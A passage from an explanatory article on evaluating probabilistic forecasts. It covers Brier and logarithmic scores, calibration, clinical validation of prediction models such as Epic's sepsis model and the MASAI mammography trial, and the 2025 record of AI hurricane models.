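Meteorologists call these terms reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Despite the name, a lower reliability value is better. B's reliability is 0 and its resolution is 0.6 × (0.1 − 0.3)² + 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.06. Uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for every forecaster, because it depends only on how often it rains.

| Forecaster | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
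|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| B | 0 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

C's problem is easy to repair, because anyone who has C's record can read "0%" as 10% and "100%" as 60% to get B's forecasts. No such correction would turn A's forecasts into B's. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert make the general point that statistical correction can, in principle, always restore reliability but cannot improve resolution. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which gave all-or-nothing answers in Fezzi's study of cancer trials, had much the same problem as C.

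Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains the split more simply. Reliability is how much recalibrating the forecasts would improve the score, and resolution is how much better the recalibrated forecasts score than the constant forecast. The same subtraction works for other scores. Bröcker showed in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that every score in the large family described next has such a split.

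If a model gives 1,000 different probabilities on 1,000 occasions, each observed frequency f is 0 or 1, and the model appears to have perfect resolution. Analysts usually avoid this by grouping similar probabilities into bins, but then the three terms no longer add up exactly.

### Scores that reward honesty

In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau worried that forecasters would tailor their forecasts to the scoring system, since working out which forecast will score well may be easier than working out the weather. A proper scoring rule addresses this by giving forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score.

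To see that the Brier score qualifies, suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is q but reports p. The expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is smallest when p = q. Reporting any other p raises the expected penalty by (p − q)².

Other reasonable-looking scores fail this test. One is the unsquared distance between the forecast and the outcome. A forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 30% and says so expects an error of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, but saying 0% lowers it to 0.30. Under this score, forecasters would do better by forecasting as C does than by reporting what they believe. The percentage correct has the same flaw, since Finley would have scored higher by never forecasting a tornado.

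Brier's colleagues tried the new score on rain forecasts for six-hour periods. Brier attributed most of their early criticism to misunderstanding, or to disillusionment at how rarely they could forecast rain with much confidence.

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is −ln p, where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If it rains after a forecast of 60%, the score is 0.51, and if it rains after a forecast of 10%, it is 2.30. Lower is again better. A forecaster who assigns 0% to an outcome that then happens gets an infinite penalty, which no later success can offset. Forecaster C gets that penalty on each of the 22 days C gets wrong.

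Many forecasts concern a quantity, such as tomorrow's temperature, and give a whole range of values with probabilities attached. The usual score for these in meteorology is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here F(x) is the forecast probability that the quantity will be x or less, y is the value that occurred, and 1{y ≤ x} is 1 if y is at most x and 0 otherwise. For each threshold x, the expression in the integral is the Brier score for the question "will it be x or less?", and the integral adds these scores over all thresholds. Suppose a forecaster gives 20°C and 22°C equal chances and the day reaches 26°C. The squared error is 0.25 between 20 and 22 and 1 between 22 and 26, so the CRPS is 0.5 + 4 = 4.5 degrees. For a forecast of a single number, the CRPS is the size of the error, so a prediction of 21°C would have scored 5.

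All three scores would rank a perfect forecaster first in the long run. They can rank other forecasters differently, even with unlimited data, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*. The choice matters in practice because forecasting sites use different scores. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

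### Skill against a baseline

A raw score means little by itself. In a desert where it rains one day in a hundred, a forecaster who says 1% every morning gets a Brier score of 0.0099, far better than B's 0.15, and knows nothing about the weather beyond the average. Meteorologists therefore report skill, the share of the baseline's error that a forecast removes:

skill = 1 − (forecast's score / baseline's score)

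With A as the baseline, B's skill is 1 − 0.15/0.21, or 29%. C's is −5%. The desert forecaster's is zero.

Skill is also a fairer measure of Finley's forecasts. If "tornado" means 100% and "no tornado" means 0%, his Brier score is 95/2,803, or 0.034. A forecaster who said 1.8% every time, the actual frequency, would have scored 0.018, so Finley's skill was about −90%. If readers had instead taken "tornado" to mean 28% and "no tornado" to mean 0.9%, his score would have been 0.015 and his skill 14%. That skill figure is slightly too high, because the 28% and 0.9% come from the same three months as the test, but most of what was wrong with Finley's forecasts was how he expressed them.

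A forecast's measured skill depends heavily on the baseline. Siegert examined forecasts of average summer temperature in Europe, issued one to three months ahead, for 1983 to 2009. Their average CRPS was 0.138 degrees. A baseline that gave the same historical spread of temperatures every year scored 0.215, so the forecasts had 36% skill. But Europe warmed over the period, and a baseline that also used the previous summer's temperature scored 0.179, which cuts the skill to 23%. Siegert offers this as an illustration, not a full evaluation, but it shows how a baseline that ignores an obvious trend can inflate a model's measured skill. A new forecasting model should have to beat whatever its users would otherwise rely on.

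A baseline can also be unfairly strong. Forecaster A knew that exactly 30% of the days would be rainy, which nobody knows in advance. If earlier years had suggested 20%, a constant forecast of 20% would have scored 0.22, and B's skill would be 32%. H. H. Clayton made this objection to Gilbert's method in 1889, arguing that it gives forecasters no credit for foreseeing an unusual season.

Skill scores are better suited to reporting results than to paying forecasters. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that skill scores are generally improper, even when they are built from a proper score. A forecaster can gain a little by reporting probabilities that differ from their true beliefs, though for the Brier score this gain becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

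### Rare disasters

Suppose the true chance of a dam overflowing this month is 1%, and a model says 0.1%. This error raises the model's expected Brier score by (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081. Saying 50.9% when the true chance is 50% raises it by the same amount, although that error would hardly ever matter.

The difference between a 1% and a 0.1% chance of overflow would matter to the dam's operators. Suppose they can lower the water for $1 million, and an overflow would do $500 million of damage. The expected damage is $5 million at a 1% chance, so they should act, but $0.5 million at 0.1%, so they should not. If the true chance is 1% and they trust the model's 0.1%, they lose $4 million on average each time.

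The logarithmic score takes the error more seriously. Its expected cost is

0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) ≈ 0.014,

which is about 87 times what it charges for the slip from 50% to 50.9%. The underestimate raises the expected logarithmic score by 25%, from 0.056 to 0.070. It raises the expected Brier score by less than 1%.

The two scores can rank the same two models differently. Suppose another model gives a probability of 3%. Its expected Brier penalty is 0.0004, five times that of the model that gave 0.1%. Its expected logarithmic penalty is 0.009, about a third less than that of the 0.1% model. The dam's operators should prefer the 3% model because its forecast, though wrong, leads them to lower the water.

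Averaging makes the problem worse, because most questions in a typical test are not about disasters. Suppose a test has 900 everyday questions and 100 like the one about the dam. A model that understates the probability of all 100 disasters tenfold adds only 0.0000081 to its expected average Brier score. If it scores 0.001 better on each everyday question than a model that gives the correct 1% for the disasters, it gains more than a hundred times as much as it loses and gets the better average. Luck can also hide the error. There is a 37% chance that none of 100 independent 1% disasters happens, and in that case the model that gave 0.1% also scores better on the disaster questions, under either score.

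One response is to give more weight to the outcomes that matter. For example, a threshold-weighted CRPS for rainfall can count only the thresholds above 100 millimetres and remain proper. The weights have to be part of the score from the start, because scoring only the events that turned out extreme rewards forecasters who predict extremes too often. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) is named after this problem.

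Weighting also has limits. Waghmare and Ziegel describe a proof that, under weak conditions, a forecast's expected score can be arbitrarily close to the best possible even if the forecast has the wrong kind of tail (the probabilities it assigns to increasingly extreme values). An excellent average score is therefore little reason to trust a model's predictions about the worst cases. Evidence about those cases has to come from elsewhere, such as a physical understanding of how dams fail.

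### Calibrated overall, wrong where it matters

Calibration is also an average, so it can hide errors. Forecaster A gave a 30% chance of rain every day and was perfectly calibrated over 100 days. But it rained on 10% of the 60 days that B recognised as drier and on 60% of the other 40, so A's forecast was too high for the first group and too low for the second.

In medicine, a model can be calibrated overall and still give the same risk to two groups of patients whose true risks differ. Suppose it gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk of a heart attack and 100 of them have one. If 800 of the patients come from one group and have 40 of the heart attacks, that group's true risk was 5%. The other 200 patients have 60, so their true risk was 30%. A hospital that treats everyone whose predicted risk is above 20% would treat none of the 1,000, although the smaller group clearly needed treatment.

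Errors can cancel even more completely than this. Gneiting and colleagues simulated an example devised by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, in which a master forecaster assigns each day's temperature forecast at random to one of three students. One always forecasts too high, one always forecasts too low, and the third gives too wide a range. The usual check is whether 10% of outcomes fall below the forecaster's 10th percentile, 20% below the 20th percentile, and so on. Over 10,000 simulated days, the students' combined record looked almost perfect. In theory, it is never off by more than about a third of a percentage point, even though every forecast is wrong. With some strategies, a forecaster can pass calibration tests while knowing nothing about the subject.

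Sorting the forecasts by student would expose the problem. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, similarly warns in its guide to checking forecasts that pooling samples can mask variations in performance. But it is hard to know how to sort them. A hospital can check its model separately by sex, age and clinic, but it can't check a division nobody has thought of, and anyone who tries enough divisions will find some that look bad by chance. It helps to choose the subgroups before seeing the results, starting with those for whom an error would do the most harm.

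Forecasts close to 0% or 100% need a separate check because a serious error there may barely change the reliability term. Suppose a model makes 10,000 forecasts, 200 of them at 1%, and 10 of those 200 events happen. The observed frequency is 5%, five times the forecast. Yet these forecasts add only 0.02 × (0.05 − 0.01)², or 0.000032, to the reliability term, and their point on an ordinary calibration plot is almost on the line. The error is clear only when the 10 events that happened are compared with the 2 that the forecasts implied.

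## Clinical trials: from accurate predictions to better outcomes

A hospital that buys an accurate model may find that its patients do no better. The doctors may ignore the warnings, or the model may flag only patients they were already treating. Medical researchers therefore test a model's accuracy and its effect on patients separately, in steps that get slower and more expensive:

| Test | What researchers do | What it can show | What it leaves open |
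|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest | Score the model on old records, usually from the hospitals that supplied its training data | Whether the records contain a usable signal | Whether the signal came from leakage or exists elsewhere |
| External validation | Score the same model on another hospital's patients | Whether accuracy survives a change of patients and record-keeping | Whether the model works on data as they arrive |
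| Silent trial | Run the model on live patients and hide its output | Accuracy in the intended setting, and how many alerts staff would get | How staff would respond |
| Early live use | Show the output to clinicians, usually on a small scale | Whether people understand and follow it, and what new mistakes occur | Whether patients benefit |
| Randomised trial | Let chance decide which patients get care that uses the model | The effect on patients | Whether other hospitals, staff or software versions would get the same effect |

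Many hospitals start using a model on the strength of the developer's own figures. The best-known example is a model for predicting sepsis.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is an extreme response to infection in which the body damages its own organs. About one in three people who die in US hospitals have it. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise as it develops. In 2018 Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released a model that gives each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83.

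University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 of their own patients in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63. It raised alerts in 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight people to find one case. It also added little to what doctors already knew. Of the 2,552 sepsis cases, it flagged only 183 (7%) in which doctors had not given antibiotics in time.

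According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic's developers defined sepsis as whatever hospitals had billed as sepsis, and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input, so it could get credit for flagging patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis. When a later Michigan study kept only the predictions made before treatment began, the AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, which is no better than guessing. Kapoor and Narayanan would call this leakage, like using blood-pressure drugs to predict high blood pressure.

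The Michigan result was fairly typical. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 11 sites and found an average AUC of 0.65. Nine of the sites belonged to a single hospital network, yet their AUCs ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. About 12% of patients had sepsis at the two sites with the lowest AUCs, compared with 4% and 5% at the two with the highest. The AUC does not depend directly on how common a disease is, so the variation more likely comes from the kind of patient each hospital treats. When nearly everyone on a ward is very ill, abnormal readings do little to distinguish the patients who have sepsis.

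A hospital's patients can also change quickly. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each hospital system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Staff received 43% more alerts even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients, because they had cancelled routine operations. Michigan's nurses complained, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020. The study did not measure whether the extra alerts were wrong. Many of the remaining patients were sicker, but the usual response to a sepsis alert is meant for bacterial infections and may not suit someone with COVID-19.

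Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can retrain on its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits to four US health systems. The new version's AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, which this time agreed with Epic's own figures. The old version's AUC on the same patients was between 0.65 and 0.84.

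Most alerts from the new version are still false. When Wong and colleagues set the alert threshold to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. At Michigan, 30% of the patients with sepsis met the definition within an hour of arriving and before a blood count was available, which is too early for the model to give a reliable score. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

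Measured accuracy also depends on what counts as a prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, examined the new version at three hospitals in the Boston area. When they scored it once per hospital stay, it had an AUC of 0.86 and raised six false alerts for every true one. The AUC was only 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one, when they scored it hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours.

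The per-stay method is generous because it takes a sepsis patient's highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any earlier false alarm. Also, half of the patients without sepsis went home within about five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. Wong and colleagues got higher AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 when they scored individual predictions over a 12-hour window, perhaps because their hospitals, unlike those in Boston, had retrained the model. Still, nurses have to answer alerts one at a time, and they can learn little from the per-stay figure about how often an alert will be worth answering.

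### Silent trials and early live use

In a silent trial, the model makes predictions from live data, but clinicians can't see them. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists "shadow trial" among the other names for this design. A silent trial can reveal practical faults that a test on tidy old records would miss, such as a laboratory result that arrives too late to use.

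Running a model silently also keeps it from influencing the outcomes. At Wong and colleagues' four health systems, staff saw the alerts. An alert may prompt a doctor to order a blood culture and antibiotics. Those orders were part of the study's definition of sepsis, so an alert could help make its own prediction count as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge the problem but point out that recorded sepsis was no more common than before, and that the old version had already been sending alerts. They would have preferred to run both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts.

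Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the new version silently at nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham system. They trained it on visits from early 2023, tested it on 198,494 visits between March and August 2024, and scored the same predictions against three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUC was 0.85 under one definition and 0.94 under another, and the share of visits with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%. At a threshold that caught 82% of cases under the definition used in training, the model would have flagged a fifth of all visits. Staff would have had to check about nine patients per real case, and the median warning would have come 3.4 hours ahead. A hospital can use these figures to decide whether it has enough nurses, and the silent test produced them without exposing any patient to a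 misleading alert.

Most silent trials report less. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* searched for those published from 2015 to 2025 and included 75 of the 891 articles it found. The trials differed widely in what they called the method, how they described it and why they used it. The great majority reported AUC and similar statistics. Far fewer checked the model's output against what clinicians established about the patients, and those checks varied greatly in thoroughness. The trials also gave relatively little attention to how staff would use the model.

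No formal guidelines for silent trials exist yet. Melissa McCradden, who co-wrote the review, would like the trials to become a mandatory step in adopting medical AI, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). The sepsis model's uneven record supports requiring them, although a trial that reported only an AUC would not help a hospital much.

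Even when the predictions are hidden, the outcome they are compared with may be unreliable. *The silent trial* describes a test of a model that reads kidney ultrasounds for signs of obstruction. The researchers counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient had surgery. Surgeons and patients differ over when to operate, so some of the model's apparent errors may have been disagreements about treatment.

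Once clinicians can see the output, researchers can study whether they understand it and how they respond. Learning whether patients benefit is harder, because other things change at the same time. Dutta and colleagues discuss a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying of sepsis in hospital fell by 44% after staff began receiving alerts from Epic's model. But the study identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases. Suppose a hospital records 100 cases one year and 20 of the patients die. The next year it records another 100 such cases, again with 20 deaths, plus 50 mild cases that it would previously have missed, with one death. The death rate drops from 20% to 14% even though the alerts saved nobody.

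### A randomised trial of breast screening

According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the evidence that AI helps clinicians detect disease is strongest in breast screening and colonoscopy, where researchers have run randomised trials. The largest of the breast screening trials is Sweden's MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening or screening with AI.

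In ordinary screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, and the second can see the first one's opinion. In the AI group, a program called Transpara first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, set so that about a tenth of mammograms got each score. One radiologist then read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, justifies this cut-off with earlier backtests, in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. The program also marked suspicious spots on mammograms scored 8 or higher, but the radiologists were supposed to read each image without the marks first. They were told to call back every woman in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm.

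The radiologists knew which group they were reading for. So that they couldn't choose it, each rolled a die before every session. A roll of 1 to 3 meant ordinary screening, and 4 to 6 meant the AI group.

An interim check after about 80,000 women could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had been 3 cancers per 1,000 women or lower, but the rate was 6.1. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the full trial's results. Radiologists using AI found 338 cancers among 53,043 women (6.4 per 1,000), while those working without it found 262 among 52,872 (5.0 per 1,000). The AI group required 61,248 readings, 44% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. About 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm.

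Finding more cancers is not always good, because some tumours grow too slowly to ever harm the patient. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years. Screening missed these cancers or they grew quickly afterwards, and they tend to be more dangerous.

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). Before the trial, the researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 1.20, meaning that they would accept up to 20% more interval cancers in view of the time saved. Because the upper limit of 1.18 is below 1.20, the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not worse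 by more than the margin. It did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes 1. The press summary carried by ecancer, *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), wrongly presents the 12% reduction as an established effect. An expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* calls the reduction nonsignificant, though the panel still expects AI to have a place in screening.

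Gommers and colleagues also report sensitivity, the share of cancers caught by screening out of all those found at screening or between screenings. It was 80.5% with AI (338 of 420) and 73.8% without (262 of 355). Specificity, the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists cleared, was 98.5% in both groups.

The rise in sensitivity is real but easy to overrate. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers. If all of them would otherwise have surfaced within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers. It had 11 fewer, and even the favourable end of the confidence interval implies only about 33 fewer. So without AI, most of the extra cancers would probably have surfaced more than two years later or never. Hernström and colleagues still give some reason to think that many were clinically important. Most were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph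 nodes, and AI found no more of the lowest-grade early tumours than ordinary screening did. Later rounds should help settle this, because if AI mainly finds dangerous cancers sooner, the next screening should find fewer of them.

MASAI tested one version of one program, with one make of mammography machine, in southwest Sweden. The researchers did not record race or ethnicity. All but two of the trial's 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. A clinic with less experienced radiologists might do worse with a single reader, or might gain more from the program's marks. Since at least one radiologist read every mammogram, the trial does not support screening by AI alone.

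### Reporting rules and software updates

A reader who wants to apply the results of a trial like MASAI has to know exactly what the researchers tested. Four checklists set out what a published study of medical AI should disclose. TRIPOD+AI (2024) applies to studies that build or validate a prediction model. Its items include how the researchers defined the outcome and handled missing data, how well calibrated the model was, and how it performed in different groups of patients. DECIDE-AI (2022) applies to studies of a system's early use in patient care. Its items include who the users were, what training they had, how often they departed from the system's advice, what errors occurred, and whether anyone changed the software during the study.

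SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, both from 2020, are guidelines for the plan and the final report of a randomised trial, respectively. Under both, researchers should state the algorithm's version, how staff obtained and selected its inputs, how they handled missing or poor inputs, what skills users needed, how the output entered into decisions, and how the system's errors were analysed. The MASAI papers give much of this information. For example, they name Transpara version 1.7.0 and report that 342 mammograms in the AI group got an ordinary reading because the software failed. The analysis rightly kept those women in the AI group, because software will also fail in everyday use.

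Many studies disclose much less. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found 131 studies of 36 products that analyse images of the eye. Only 27% of the studies stated the model's version, and 38% were independent of the manufacturer. Seven products had no peer-reviewed evidence.

The version matters because manufacturers update their software. In December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) finalised guidance that lets a manufacturer include a "predetermined change control plan" in its original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test each one and what risks might follow. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. The European Union's AI Act similarly does not treat a change as a substantial modification if the provider specified it in advance and the original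 assessment covered it.

Requiring a new trial for every update would leave hospitals with old software, so some arrangement of this kind is necessary. But a manufacturer will often test an update by measuring its accuracy on stored cases. If a later version of Transpara ranked mammograms more accurately, radiologists might also rely on it more and look less carefully themselves, which a test on stored images would not detect. Retraining a model after hospitals have started to use it is also risky, because the new data reflect what doctors did in response to the old predictions.

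### Predictions that change what they predict

Suppose a hospital gives a demanding cancer treatment to all of its 200 patients. Half have large tumours, and 40 of those 100 survive. The other half have small tumours, and 80 survive. A model trained on these records correctly predicts a 40% chance of survival for the first group and 80% for the second. Its AUC is 0.71.

The hospital then decides to spare patients the treatment if their predicted survival is below 50%. Without it, only 10 of the next 100 patients with large tumours survive, 30 fewer than would have survived with it. Patients with small tumours do as well as before. The AUC still rises to 0.85, because the model predicted that patients with large tumours would do worse than patients with small tumours, and the gap between the two groups is now wider.

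| | Everyone treated | Treatment guided by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with large tumours | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Survivors with small tumours | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| AUC of the same predictions | 0.71 | 0.85 |

A calibration check would show a change, since the model predicted 40% survival and only 10% survived. But the hospital might conclude that the model had overestimated survival and retrain it. The new model would predict 10%, the hospital would keep withholding treatment, and 10% would survive. The predictions would then be both calibrated and more discriminating than the originals, and the mistake would be invisible in the hospital's records.

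Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that this hazard is general. For a simplified case with one yes-or-no treatment, they mathematically describe a set of models that harm a group of patients when doctors act on them, but whose discrimination is at least as good afterwards as before. They also show that a model well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for treatment decisions. If 40% of a group survived before and 40% survive afterwards, acting on the model has not changed that group's survival.

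That last conclusion applies only to the outcome the model predicts. If the cancer treatment had never worked, withholding it would have left survival unchanged and spared patients its side effects. Similarly, MASAI's clearest benefit was a 44% reduction in radiologists' workload, while interval cancers stayed within the agreed margin.

A useful warning can make a model look less accurate. Suppose a model correctly gives 100 patients a 50% risk of a dangerous infection and another 900 a 5% risk. If nobody acts, 50 patients in the first group and 45 in the second fall ill, and the model's AUC is 0.74. Now suppose doctors give preventive treatment to the 100 high-risk patients, and only 5 of them fall ill. The model has helped to prevent 45 of the 95 infections. But both groups now fall ill at the same rate, so its AUC drops to 0.5, the score for random guessing, and 95 of its 100 warnings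 look false. If the hospital retrained the model on these patients, the new version would rate all of them as low-risk. Doctors might then stop the preventive treatment, and the infections would return.

A model's accuracy after its introduction thus reflects both its predictions and what people did about them, and the two can't be separated from the accuracy figure alone. A silent trial avoids this problem by withholding the predictions from anyone who could act on them. But it measures accuracy only under the old treatment, and both of these imaginary models would have passed it.

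A randomised trial compares patients whose doctors use the model with similar patients whose doctors do not. Because chance decides who is in which group, any difference in outcomes larger than chance could produce comes from using the model. In a trial of the cancer model, 60% of patients would survive under the old policy and 45% under the new one, regardless of the model's AUC. In a trial of the infection model, 9.5% of patients would fall ill without it and 5% with it. Doctors who treat patients in both groups may apply what they learn from the model to patients in the group without it, which would hide part of its effect. Researchers can avoid this by randomising whole wards or hospitals.

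Trials are slow and need many patients. MASAI needed 100,000 women to test a 20% margin and reported its main result almost five years after it began. *AI as an intervention* therefore recommends making better use of existing data before a trial, through silent trials and off-policy evaluation, which uses old records to estimate what would have happened if doctors had followed the model. Such estimates assume the records contain whatever led doctors to treat one patient and not another, which is often untrue. A hospital can later replace the estimate with a trial because it will have more patients, but a government weighing a policy it can adopt only once has no comparison group and has to rely on conditional forecasts.

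## Distribution shift and the record of AI weather models

A sepsis model's accuracy did not always carry over from one hospital to another. A weather model's record should carry over more easily, because the physics of the atmosphere is the same every year, which makes concept shift unlikely. But a summer may be hotter, or a hurricane may strengthen faster, than any in the model's training data.

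Weather forecasting is unusually well suited to testing how AI models perform under distribution shift. Forecasting centres issue forecasts several times a day, measure their errors within days, and keep public archives. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* page lists the errors of individual Atlantic forecasts back to 1970.

Physics-based weather models start from the current state of the atmosphere and solve the equations that govern it, which requires a supercomputer. AI models start from the same state but apply relationships learned from decades of past weather, and they finish in minutes. The physical equations still apply when a temperature record is broken, but an AI model may have to extrapolate. Comparing the two types of model should therefore show whether AI models fail in unprecedented weather.

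### DeepMind's first hurricane season

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) first used AI models in live forecasting in 2025. The most successful was one that Google DeepMind had developed with NHC. The test was prospective, and NHC scored the model by the rules it applies to its own forecasts.

Every six hours, NHC predicts the position of a storm's centre and its maximum wind speed at eight times between 12 and 120 hours ahead. After the season, analysts work out each storm's actual path and strength from all the available data. The track error is the distance between the predicted and actual positions, and the intensity error is the difference in maximum wind speed. NHC compares models only on forecasts that all of them made. DeepMind's model arrived too late for the first two Atlantic storms, so the comparison leaves them out.

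*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives these average errors for the Atlantic. The DeepMind figures are for the average of its ensemble, a set of slightly different forecasts that shows the range of possible outcomes.

| Atlantic, 2025 | 12 h | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Track error (nautical miles)** | | | | | | |
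| DeepMind | 19.6 | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| Official NHC forecast | 20.4 | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| European physics model | 22.4 | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 126.2 | 174.5 |
| US physics model (GFS) | 26.8 | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |
| **Intensity error (knots)** | | | | | | |
| DeepMind | 7.1 | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| Official NHC forecast | 6.1 | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
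| US hurricane model (HAFS-A) | 7.2 | 10.7 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 21.8 |
| European physics model | 9.2 | 14.8 | 24.3 | 29.6 | 32.2 | 35.3 |
| **Number of track forecasts** | 193 | 170 | 135 | 103 | 78 | 59 |

DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors in the comparison up to four days ahead. At three days, its track error was 18% below that of the official forecast and about half that of the GFS. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the official ones. In the eastern Pacific, its four-day track error was 27% below the official one (56.7 nautical miles against 77.8), but the official intensity forecasts were better at every lead time.

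NHC's forecasters could see DeepMind's output before they issued the official forecast, so the official forecast is not an independent comparison. The sample is also effectively smaller than 103, because the 103 three-day forecasts for the Atlantic come from about eleven storms, and two forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to share the same error.

The season was partly a test under changed conditions. Three of the five Atlantic hurricanes reached Category 5, the top of the scale, and only one year on record has had more Category 5 hurricanes. NHC judges how difficult a season was by running a simple statistical baseline that uses only a storm's current behavior and how past storms developed. The baseline's five-day intensity errors were 90% larger than in the previous five years, and the official forecast's were 50% larger. DeepMind's model stayed close to the official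 forecast throughout, which is good evidence that its accuracy did not depend on an easy year.

The model did less well in the hardest cases, a weakness that the average intensity errors don't show. These were cases of rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 30 knots in 24 hours. According to Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin (2025), in *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview*, the official forecasts predicted more of these episodes than any model did, and DeepMind's model performed about as well as an older physics-based hurricane model.

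Skill at one task does not guarantee skill at another. The European weather centre's AI model predicted hurricane tracks about as well as DeepMind's in 2025, but its intensity forecasts were worse than simple climatology, according to WPLG Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). In August 2026 the centre introduced a correction that cut the intensity error by two-thirds in backtests on 2025. The correction applies only to the single-forecast version of the model, but professional forecasters mostly use the ensemble.

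### How forecasters came to use it

NHC and its partners tested the AI models before forecasters used any of them for real decisions. According to the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, forecasters began to treat the models' output as one more piece of guidance as they gained experience during 2025. DeepMind's forecasts were accurate from the start, but people could rely on them only once they had a track record. Norcross recalls in *Thinking about El Niño, Hurricane Season 2026, and AI* that for most of the season forecasters did not know how much weight to give them.

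The season's worst storm, Hurricane Melissa, struck Jamaica in October 2025. Four days ahead, the official forecast put its landfall within 11 nautical miles of the actual location, and forecasters gave almost three days' notice that it would arrive as a Category 5 hurricane. Hogsett says the AI models showed the likely track and intensity very early, but he warns against judging a model by one storm and notes that traditional models did better on other storms. AI and physics-based models make different kinds of errors, so forecasters learn something when the two disagree.

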